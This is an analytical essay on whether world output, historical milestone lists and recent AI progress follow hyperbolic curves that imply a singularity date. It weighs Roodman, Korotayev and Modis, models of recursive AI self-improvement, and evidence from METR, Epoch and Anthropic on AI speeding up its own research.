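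Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology, where researchers estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. These records show bursts of growth in different regions at different times, which the archaeologists tend to link to the start of intensive farming. Christiano doubts that the method can track changes in growth, because people who change how they live also leave different things behind. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that the data are useless for this purpose. His conclusion that nobody knows much about growth rates before modern times seems right.

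### One curve or several phases?

The main alternative to a single hyperbola is a series of exponential phases. Hanson divides economic history into hunting, farming and industry, each with a steady growth rate, and finds that the economy grew over a hundred times faster in each new phase than in the one before. On this account, growth accelerated during the two transitions and hardly at all within each phase.

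Garfinkel favours a version of this view in which the Industrial Revolution removed some barrier to growth. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and coal removed that limit. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops and land reclamation, so Kremer's loop may overstate the importance of invention. China also had about 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, but most of the key inventions of the Industrial Revolution were British. This is awkward for explanations based on population size, but it doesn't refute them, because Kremer's loop concerns the total number of people who share ideas, wherever the ideas first appear.

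Christiano replies that a model with three phases has more parameters than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He adds that it fits terribly after 1500, the only period for which Garfinkel trusts the data. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries need not be a clean switch between two exponentials. He also points out that crops from the Americas caused part of the population surge after 1500, so that period is a poor sample of normal growth. Christiano has the better argument about simplicity, but simplicity is little help in choosing between the models when the early figures may be wrong by half or more.

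The economic historian Anton Howes offers a reason why the measured economy might accelerate suddenly even if invention didn't. An improvement's effect on total output depends on the size of the industry that adopts it. Even a large advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most people worked on farms.

Roodman points out, in discussing Hanson's work, that separate growth phases can also lead to a singularity date. Suppose that every phase multiplies output by the same amount and runs 100 times faster than the last. If the first phase takes 200 years, the second takes two years and the third about a week. All the phases after the first take a little over two years in total, so output becomes infinite on a definite date, even though growth within each phase is exponential.

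Hanson extrapolates only to the next transition. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his conclusion that the world economy "could see a very dramatic change within the next century" if the next transition resembles the earlier ones. Output would then double in weeks or even days. This forecast rests on two past transitions, and Hanson's model includes no mechanism that would cause a third. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman objects that he has seen no compact equation in which the state of the economy produces such a series of jumps. Garfinkel can point to models of a single jump, such as one in which industry overtakes farming once technology is good enough, but these explain the Industrial Revolution without implying that another jump will follow.

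### What B above zero settles

Roodman and Garfinkel disagreed partly about definitions. Garfinkel mostly tested B = 1 in his essay, but he accepted Roodman's point that any B above zero implies a singularity date.

However, a small B puts the date a long way off. The time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. For an economy that is on its curve and growing at 3% a year, the singularity is about 60 years away if B is 0.55 and more than 300 years away if B is 0.1. Roodman's point settles whether a date exists, but a singularity this century also requires a fairly large B.

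When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes 1 and narrowly excludes the 0.55 that Roodman found for output. It includes zero, so the growth could have been exponential, but also many positive values that would lead to a singularity. Garfinkel said that if the data were perfect, he would count them as consistent with the hypothesis as long as B was not significantly below 0.5, so his result is borderline by his own standard. He gives it little weight because the data are so bad.

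Garfinkel and Roodman also used different periods. Garfinkel wanted to know whether Kremer's loop caused the Industrial Revolution, so he looked at the centuries before it. Roodman wanted to extrapolate, so he used the whole record up to 2019. Any fit that covers both sides of the Industrial Revolution is likely to give a B above zero, whether growth had accelerated over millennia or jumped once. A positive B for the whole record is therefore weak evidence that the same process will continue.

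Roodman also objected to the method, arguing that a claim that growth was "roughly" proportional to output can't fail a test unless it states how large and how independent the errors should be. Garfinkel accepted this too. They still disagree about how far to trust a simple equation over economic historians' accounts. Better population data for the years before 1500 would help more than further argument.

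### Was the singularity cancelled in 1960?

Scott Alexander's essay *1960* tries to date the end of the acceleration. He plotted the time world output took to double against the number of years remaining until 2020, both on logarithmic axes. Until about 1960, the points fall along a roughly straight line towards the early twenty-first century. After that, doubling times stop shrinking. Income per person shows a similar break. He argues that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome, given the right figures, would have forecast a singularity for the same century as a Victorian economist would.

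This has two problems. Roodman's fits become reliable only when they include data up to about 1500, so an Egyptian would have had too little history to extrapolate. One of Alexander's readers noticed that the choice of 2020 also matters. A logarithmic scale stretches out the years close to the chosen date, and replacing 2020 with 2050 or 2100 brings the recent points much nearer the line.

The slowdown is also visible without such a graph. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since the year 1, using DeLong's estimates. They took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, so the first two doublings after 1975 should have taken about ten and seven years, and all the rest would have been over by around 2007. By these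 figures, growth was fastest between 1960 and 1975, so the acceleration ended somewhat later than Alexander's title suggests.

Alexander's explanation, that growth stopped accelerating because population growth slowed, fits the timing better for world output than for the richest countries, where income per person stopped accelerating in the nineteenth century. World output could keep accelerating for decades after that because population growth was still speeding up and poorer countries were industrialising.

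The economist William Nordhaus looked for more direct signs of a coming singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If computers could easily replace other inputs to production, productivity growth should speed up and capital owners should receive a rising share of income. He found that capital's share had risen somewhat but productivity growth had not sped up, and concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the recent AI boom, so his tests can't rule out a later change.

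AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether forecasters should give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. For dating a singularity, the recent decades deserve more weight, because they have the best data and a hyperbola should be easiest to recognise in them. On Roodman's curve, annual growth would rise from about 4% in 2000 to more than 8% in 2026. World output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, and it has grown more slowly since.

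## Do milestones in evolution and technology point to one date?

Lists of milestones in evolution and technology have given singularity dates from 1981 to 2106, most of them close to the year the list was made. People know recent history in more detail than ancient history, and that alone is enough to make the milestones follow a hyperbola. Supporters of the method nevertheless think the acceleration is real and began billions of years before humans existed.

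### From milestones to a date

The method starts with a list of major transitions, such as the origin of life, the first mammals and the invention of agriculture. Dividing one by the number of years between a milestone and the next gives a rate, in milestones per year. The analyst then tries out different singularity dates. For each one, they plot the rates against the time left until that date, with both axes logarithmic, and they keep the date that puts the points closest to a straight line. If the line has a slope of −1, the rate y follows this equation, where C is a constant:

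y = C/(t* − t)

This is the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted to population, with the rate of milestones in place of the number of people. Ray Kurzweil had plotted the gaps between milestones and called the pattern exponential. According to Andrey Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), the Russian physicist Alexander Panov converted the gaps into rates in 2003, which makes the hyperbola much easier to see.

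Korotayev applied the method to two lists. Kurzweil had taken the first from Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva. It has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Panov's own list runs from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950, with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 closing the last gap. The best fits were:

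- Modis's list: y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989
- Panov's list: y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991

R² is the share of the variation the curve accounts for, so both fits look almost perfect. If we round C to 2, milestones come roughly once a century when 200 years are left before the singularity, once a millennium when 2,000 are left, and once every billion years when 2 billion are left.

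Korotayev writes that he seriously doubted both lists at first and still has many complaints about which events they include and how they date them. The agreement between them changed his mind. Modis and Panov hadn't known of each other's work and had no source in common. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven, and few of them match. The 2027 date also agrees with von Foerster's date for population, although Korotayev attributes much of that agreement to coincidence.

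### A series for technology alone

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, count only changes in how people produce things, leaving out biology. They divide the last 40,000 years into four cycles: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" cycle that began in 1955. Each cycle has six phases, and the start of each phase counts as a milestone.

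Fitting the completed phases gives a singularity date of 2018, with an R² of 0.98. That date had passed by the time the article came out, and the rate had started to fall. The phase that ended in 1955 lasted 26 years, and the next one lasted 40.

The three authors prefer a later date, which they get by adding four phases that haven't finished yet. The first phase took up about 30% of each earlier cycle. Since the first phase of the current cycle ran from 1955 to 1995, they expect the whole cycle to last about 135 years, and they divide the rest of it in the same proportions as before. Adding the four forecast phases moves the singularity date to 2106 and leaves R² at 0.98.

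So the later date comes mostly from the forecast. The last added phase starts in 2070 and lasts ten years. On the fitted curve, a ten-year phase starts about 33 years before the singularity, which puts the singularity in 2103. The forecast depends on the assumed end of the first phase. If that phase had lasted 50 years instead of 40, the same proportions would make the cycle more than 30 years longer. Korotayev told IQ.HSE, his university's magazine, that the 2106 date could be off by 20 or 30 years, but that margin seems too small.

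### A turning point or a take-off?

Korotayev thinks these dates mark an inflection point, after which technological change slows for a long time. He doesn't expect the speed-up by several orders of magnitude that the equation implies if taken literally. His main reason is that world population followed the same kind of curve until its growth slowed a few decades before its singularity date. He believes the same slowdown has already begun in technology. In his version with Grinin, technological change speeds up once more from the 2030s, mainly through medicine for an ageing population, and then slows again around 2106.

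Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, instead expects a crucial turning point around the middle of this century. Like Panov, he reads the past transitions as crises. Korotayev and two colleagues made a bolder forecast in 2025. According to an abstract on the page for *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, they put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one and expect an "era of technological singularity" to follow.

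The fitted curve can't show whether growth will slow. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) point out in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* that models of this kind leave out the limits, such as scarce resources, that would cause a slowdown. Korotayev's case for an inflection point therefore rests on the comparison with population and on signs that innovation has already slowed.

### Why a list can give a hyperbola without any acceleration

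Suppose that somebody picks milestones so that each is r times as old as the next. Their ages are then evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If a milestone happened x years before the present, the next one happened x/r years before the present, and the gap between them is:

gap = x − x/r = x(r − 1)/r

The rate is one divided by the gap. If P is the present date, then x = P − t, so:

y = [r/(r − 1)]/(P − t)

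This is the equation Korotayev fitted, with an exponent of exactly 1 and the present as the singularity date. The derivation doesn't depend on what the milestones are or what caused them. For example, a clock ticks at a constant rate of once a second, but if we list only the ticks from 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 seconds ago, the rate of the listed ticks follows a perfect hyperbola that reaches infinity now.

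If each milestone is twice as old as the next, r/(r − 1) is 2. Korotayev's values for C were 2.05 and 1.89, as we would expect if both men chose roughly one event for each halving of age. Modis's list looks like this, since each entry from the Milky Way to his milestone for 1950 is on average 2.1 times as old as the next, and the ratio is always between 1.5 and 4.

A process that really did accelerate hyperbolically would produce the same spacing, so the shape of the curve can't show whether the acceleration is real or an illusion. The agreement between Modis and Panov can't show this either. They would get matching curves from different events if they were sampling the same real acceleration, but also if they shared a habit of listing recent events more densely.

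### How few points decide the date

The rates on Modis's list range from one milestone in 6 billion years to one in 45 years, a factor of more than 100 million. Over such a wide range, almost any curve that rises steadily in the right proportion has a high R². Korotayev's curve has an R² of 0.999 even though it typically misses the individual rates by about 20%.

Moving the singularity date barely changes the fit. The table shows R² on Modis's list for each date, using an exponent of 1 and the best value of C for that date.

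| Singularity date | R² |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.999 |
| 2029 | 0.999 |
| 2100 | 0.998 |
| 2200 | 0.996 |

This is because a century is tiny compared with the age of most milestones on the list. Changing the date from 2029 to 2129 increases the time between a milestone and that date by 0.01% for a milestone a million years ago and by about 1% for one 10,000 years ago. It more than doubles the time for the 1950 milestone, so only the last few milestones can be used to distinguish the two dates.

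The last few gaps between milestones don't agree very well on a date. With C at 2, a gap should be half as long as the time left before the singularity when the gap starts, so each gap implies its own singularity date. The last three on Modis's list imply 2025, 2000 and 2040, and the three before them imply 1557, 2362 and 2089. Adding the personal computer at 1975 would also change the result, because it would split the final gap into two that imply 2000 and 2015 instead of 2040.

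Different methods also give different dates for the same list:

| List | Who fitted it | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov's | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |
| Panov's | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Modis's | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis's | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |
| Technology only, finished phases | Grinin and colleagues | 2018 |
| Technology only, with forecasts | Grinin and colleagues | 2106 |

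Panov assumed that each gap between milestones was shorter than the last by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67. Gaps that shrink this way add up to a finite time, so the milestones converge on a definite date, like the shrinking growth phases in Roodman's example. Bellina and colleagues instead made the curve pass exactly through the last measured rate, and they warn that the predicted date depends strongly on where the list of milestones ends.

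They also seem to have made a mistake in calculating 2058. Modis counted years back from 2000, but they counted the same ages back from 2020, which moves his 1950 milestone to 1970. Correcting this changes their date to about 2038. That is compatible with Korotayev's 2029, given their margin of error, but still 22 years later than their date for Panov's list. Korotayev's dates for the two lists were only two years apart, so that close agreement depended a lot on his choice of method.

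### Biased perception and Korotayev's reply

The Weber–Fechner law in psychology might explain why people space milestones this way. It holds that people perceive differences relative to the size of what they are comparing, so they easily notice an extra candle in a room with two candles but not in a room with 200. If people perceive time similarly, the 50 years between 1900 and 1950 would seem long, while 50 years in the Bronze Age would hardly seem worth dividing up. Better records of recent events would have the same effect.

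Korotayev addressed this objection in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (2020). He accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series but argues that the pattern in the two lists comes mainly from a real acceleration.

His best evidence is population, because nobody chooses which people to count. If more people have more ideas, as in Kremer's model, the rate of milestones should be proportional to population. Korotayev (2022), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reports a correlation of 0.997 between population and the rates from Panov's list. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Panov's list has only eight transitions in the last 40,000 years, and two accelerating series will correlate anyway, as population and carbon dioxide do. Human population also can't explain why milestones seem to speed up over the billions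 of years before humans existed.

Korotayev also cites a finding by Alexey Fomin that population grew by about the same factor, roughly 2.5 to 2.8, between each of Panov's transitions and the next. Korotayev sees this as a sign of a deep connection. But if population is proportional to 1/(t* − t), it grows by the same factor between any dates evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left before t*, even if nothing important happened on them.

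A better test is whether the singularity date moves with the person making the list. If bias is responsible, each generation should find a singularity close to its own time. Korotayev's history of the subject contains several examples:

- In 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated a date of 1921, although a second version of his calculation gave 2025.
- In 2001 Sergey Grinchenko got 1981.
- In 2002 Modis found that change was fastest around 2000.
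- In 2003 Panov began presenting the calculations that gave him 2004.

The sample is small, the writers used different methods, and Adams's second date counts in Korotayev's favour. Even so, the dates tend to vary with the author, and bias explains this more easily than a law of evolution with a fixed singularity does.

Some of the acceleration must be real, since technology changed more between 1800 and 2000 than in any two centuries of the Stone Age. But the milestone lists don't show that it follows a single 4-billion-year hyperbola, or that we can date the singularity to within decades.

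### Modis against the singularity

Modis never accepted how Kurzweil used his list of milestones. He argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth processes that look exponential always turn out to be S-curves, which level off. He estimates that growth beyond Kurzweil's "knee", the point where the curve seems to turn sharply upwards, can amount to only about ten times the growth achieved so far. In *The Singularity Myth*, he complains that Kurzweil's book lacks precise definitions, careful data checks and estimates of uncertainty.

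Modis's dates are also loose. He notes that they generally represent an average of clustered events. For example, he puts the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and the first primates in one milestone, dated to 54.6 million years ago, while Panov dates the dinosaurs' extinction to 66 million years ago. Averaging gives the compiler a lot of freedom over the size of the gaps between milestones, which are the data being analyzed.

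Modis's later work uses the same milestones but fits different curves. He assumes that all major milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time to the next milestone. The added complexity is then inversely proportional to that time, which makes it equivalent to Panov's rate. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) fits these values with both an exponential and an S-curve's life cycle, which rises to a peak and then falls, and uses each fit to date future milestones. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats this with 128 milestones, of which 14 count as major.

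This has the same weakness as the singularity dates. An S-curve and an exponential are almost identical until the S-curve nears its midpoint, so the choice between them again depends on the last few milestones. Modis prefers the S-curve largely because other growth processes have followed one. That is a reasonable guess about the future, but it isn't based on the list of milestones. In 2020 he seems to have been even more sceptical. *The Singularity in Big History*, describing a book on the subject, cites him for the view that there is "no pattern at all".

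### Counting patents instead

One way around the problem is to count something that doesn't require anyone to pick out the great events. Bellina and colleagues did this with US patents from 1800 to 2020. They started from the theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things arise by combining existing ones. Among M things, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with M. If M counts the milestones so far, this gives:

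dM/dt = ν·e^(βM)

Here ν and β are constants. Each milestone multiplies the rate by the same factor, so the rate follows a hyperbola that goes to infinity at the singularity date. This would explain the pattern in the lists, but it is hard to see what combining the origin of the Milky Way with the first flowering plants would mean.

In the paper's forecast, having milestones come one at a time instead of continuously postpones the singularity by 45 years but doesn't remove it, as the paper says it would. The forecast puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which is later than the paper's singularity date. But each gap is about 1.5 times shorter than the one before, so the gaps have a finite sum. If the series continues, infinitely many milestones arrive by about 2103.

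The theory makes more sense for patents. The US patent office gives each patent one or more codes for the technologies it uses, so a patent is a combination of existing parts. The number of patents grew rapidly until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since then. The number of different codes grew linearly up to 1980, so new kinds of technology appeared at a roughly constant rate. By contrast, the rate of milestones on Korotayev's curve for Modis's list increases by a factor of 2.6 between 1900 and 1980.

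Linear growth in codes also explains the exponential growth in patents, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of codes. By 2020 there were about 160,000 codes, and the fitted model implies about 821 new patents for each new code. The mechanism that produces a singularity for milestones doesn't produce one for patents, because patents don't lead to new codes fast enough.

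Patent data also have problems. They cover one country and two centuries, the patent office decides when a technology deserves a new code, and a trivial invention counts as much as the transistor. Korotayev told IQ.HSE that many patents are "trash" and that the number of truly important ones has fallen since the 1950s and 1960s. Counting only important inventions would, if he is right, make recent growth look even slower, but somebody would again have to choose which inventions are important.

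## Is AI progress hyperbolic?

AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, but so far its progress looks more like exponential growth at a new, higher rate than like hyperbolic growth. Unlike the growth in patents, it might still lead to a singularity date, because AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI.

### The condition for a hyperbola

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a version of the equation for producing ideas to AI software:

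dA/dt = E^λ·A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. E is research effort. λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, E^λ/A^β. If β is above zero and research effort is fixed, growth slows as A rises. Past data suggest that β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies from the research organisations Epoch AI and Forethought, which found that software would not keep accelerating without additional feedback.

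AI researchers could supply that feedback. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much of it. E is then proportional to A, and with k as a constant the equation becomes:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with B = λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. Good's intelligence explosion therefore isn't guaranteed. If each improvement is much harder than the last, the machines will take longer and longer to find each one.

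### Estimating the ratio

The answer therefore depends on whether λ/β is above one. When A grows at a steady rate, E^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate by Epoch researchers that software efficiency triples every year. The leading companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, right at the threshold.

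However, AI doesn't yet do all the research, so effort doesn't rise in proportion to A. To measure how much it rises, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Doubling A adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With a ratio of 1, growth keeps accelerating on its own only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if AI had made no difference in early 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

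By these figures, the feedback loop is about 56% as strong as it would need to be for a singularity. If a fraction s of any increase in the pace of progress comes back as a further increase, the original increase is multiplied by 1 + s + s² + …, which equals 1/(1 − s). With s at 0.56, progress would eventually run 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help, and then stay at that pace for as long as staff and computing power kept growing as before. Progress can therefore double in speed without a singularity being near.

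The calculation is sensitive to how fast software is improving. The paper lists several estimates of that rate, and the table shows the result for each one with the other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | λ/β | Extra effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% |
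| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

If the last estimate, which Anson Ho of Epoch published in 2026, is right, the 9% that engineers reported would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But a tenfold gain in efficiency doesn't fit well with the other numbers. Computing power for training has grown by four or five times a year, and together with a tenfold efficiency gain, that should have raised the index by about 25 points a year. The best models have gained about 15, which is closer to the 17 or so that a threefold gain would give. Research effort has probably also grown faster since 2024, which would bring the ratio back down.

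Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a METR (2026) note, they describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair, because the threshold and the estimate are within a factor of two of each other, and the estimate relies on engineers' guesses about their own productivity.

### Computing power, experiments and human work

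The ratio could also fall as AI takes over more of the research. Researchers test ideas by training models, and by one estimate OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If computing power for experiments is the limit, many automated researchers would mostly wait for the same computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

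Better software may also need bigger computers to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which ability is min(A, T)·T, where T is the computing power used for training. If developers stopped adding computing power, ability would stop at T² however good the software became. But companies expected to have ever larger computers, so they had good reason to look for methods that suited large computers. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for different methods and find them.

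The third possible bottleneck is work that AI can't do. Suppose training has two necessary steps and AI can make only one of them more efficient. If both steps initially need the same amount of resources, reducing one step's needs to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which the paper calls a "growth spurt". Some steps also have limits on how efficient they can become. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

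The same arithmetic applies to researchers' time. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this needn't mean much faster research. If engineers originally spent half their time on other work that the research can't proceed without, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold increase in code therefore suggests either that the other work isn't a strict limit or that much of the extra code isn't very useful. One reader of his post reported testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

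According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead compares AI research to mathematics, in which AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem within about three years. He expects persistence to matter a lot in both fields, because both contain many fairly easy results that nobody has had time to look for.

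More money can relieve some of these bottlenecks. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build even better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain acceleration even without automated research, although they expect it to work more slowly.

### Two measures of progress

If AI progress is already hyperbolic, its measured growth rate should keep rising. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which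 requires success 80% of the time.

The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, or about eight doublings. This does not fit a hyperbola with B = 1, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling had taken seven months, the eighth would have taken less than two days, and the horizon would have become infinite seven months after the first doubling.

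A smaller B is harder to exclude. If the growth rate roughly doubled while the horizon rose about 270-fold, B would be between 0.10 and 0.16, which extrapolates to a singularity between 2028 and 2031. But this assumes that growth sped up gradually. If it sped up in a single step around 2024, the same numbers don't imply a singularity date.

The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests that AI progress sped up once. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In Epoch's later data, which run to September 2026, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. The index is roughly logarithmic in computing power and software efficiency, so a steady rise in points means exponential growth in those inputs.

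At that pace, the combined effect of better software and more computing power grew about 75-fold in two years. Even with a B of only 0.1, that growth should have made progress about 50% faster by the end of the period, but the index shows no speedup close to that size.

The two measures agree better than they first seem to. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, the index's pace would correspond to a doubling about every seven and a half months before 2024 and about every four months since then. These doubling times are close to those METR and the Security Institute found. Both measures are therefore consistent with exponential growth before and after a single increase in the growth rate in 2024.

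### Why one change of slope isn't enough

One increase in the growth rate shows only that something changed. For example, a new training method might improve faster than the old one, but at a steady exponential rate. The best available model would come from the old method until the new one overtook it, so the measured growth rate would rise only once.

There is a similar effect in the revenue of AI companies, where the combined growth rate can rise even if no company speeds up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic made up more of the total each year. Even if both had kept growing at those rates, the combined rate would have risen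 towards tenfold and then levelled off, so the rise doesn't by itself show that growth is feeding on itself.

Kendiukhov thinks AI will probably take over its own development gradually, so growth should start to speed up before machines match their engineers. In that case we should look for early signs of a hyperbola, but recognising one will take a long series of measurements, because any curve that gets steeper can fit just two growth rates.

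METR's newest values can't provide that series. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because METR's current set of tasks includes few that long. Claude Mythos Preview is already at that limit. For the next models, the tasks may not distinguish a horizon of 30 hours from one of 300, and an exponential and a hyperbola would diverge in that range.

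Extrapolating the horizon may also be misleading. Suppose a model has a constant chance, h, of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task. It then completes half of the tasks that are about 0.69/h hours long, and that length is its horizon. If h falls by the same amount every year, it reaches zero on a definite date, and the horizon follows an exact hyperbola with B = 1, even though the model is getting more reliable at a constant rate without any feedback.

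### A singularity on a Tuesday

Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, half-jokingly fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI
- the share of code that AI writes for users of the Copilot programming assistant

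He fitted x = k/(t* − t) + c to all five measures together, with a separate k and c for each. This produced no real date for the singularity, because the best-fitting t* was always the latest date he let the computer search. The fit kept improving as t* moved further into the future, since a small piece of a distant hyperbola is almost a straight line.

Pedersen then checked each measure separately for a date that fitted better than the dates on either side of it. Only the count of papers had one, in 2034. A reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, but correcting them didn't change the date, because the scores had never affected it. He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is accelerating.

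The joke illustrates well how easily a fitted curve yields a precise date, but his conclusion about machines doesn't follow, because the measures he used would have shown little sign of a hyperbola even if AI progress had been following one. MMLU scores and the share of code can't go above 100%, so neither could approach infinity. He had only two figures for Copilot, and a hyperbola of this form can be fitted to two points. He also took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

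### How much AI research does AI do?

A more direct approach is to measure the feedback itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Spending on AI coding help at OpenAI has risen even more steeply. A chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher there using almost no paid help in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August.

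Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress at that time. The two findings are compatible, because if AI fully automated 26% of the work and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup is 1/(1 − share automated), which reaches tenfold at 90%, so most of it would come as the share approaches 100%.

Naam pointed out that Anthropic's chart showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none of them autonomously. OpenAI's records seemed to be stronger evidence against a coming explosion. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, and it was no higher in July than its average since January. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos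 Preview at the same success rate was three hours. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but real research is evidently much harder for AI than METR's tasks.

Naam used evidence of this kind to estimate that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. If both estimates use the same threshold, a loop as weak as Naam estimated would speed up progress by only 11% to 25%.

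METR's later findings are hard to reconcile with such a weak loop. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish largely agreed, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

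This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is working, but it has several weaknesses. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of the tests have clear right answers, which suits AI better than open-ended research does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no major bottleneck ahead, but outsiders can't check the analysis behind that judgement.

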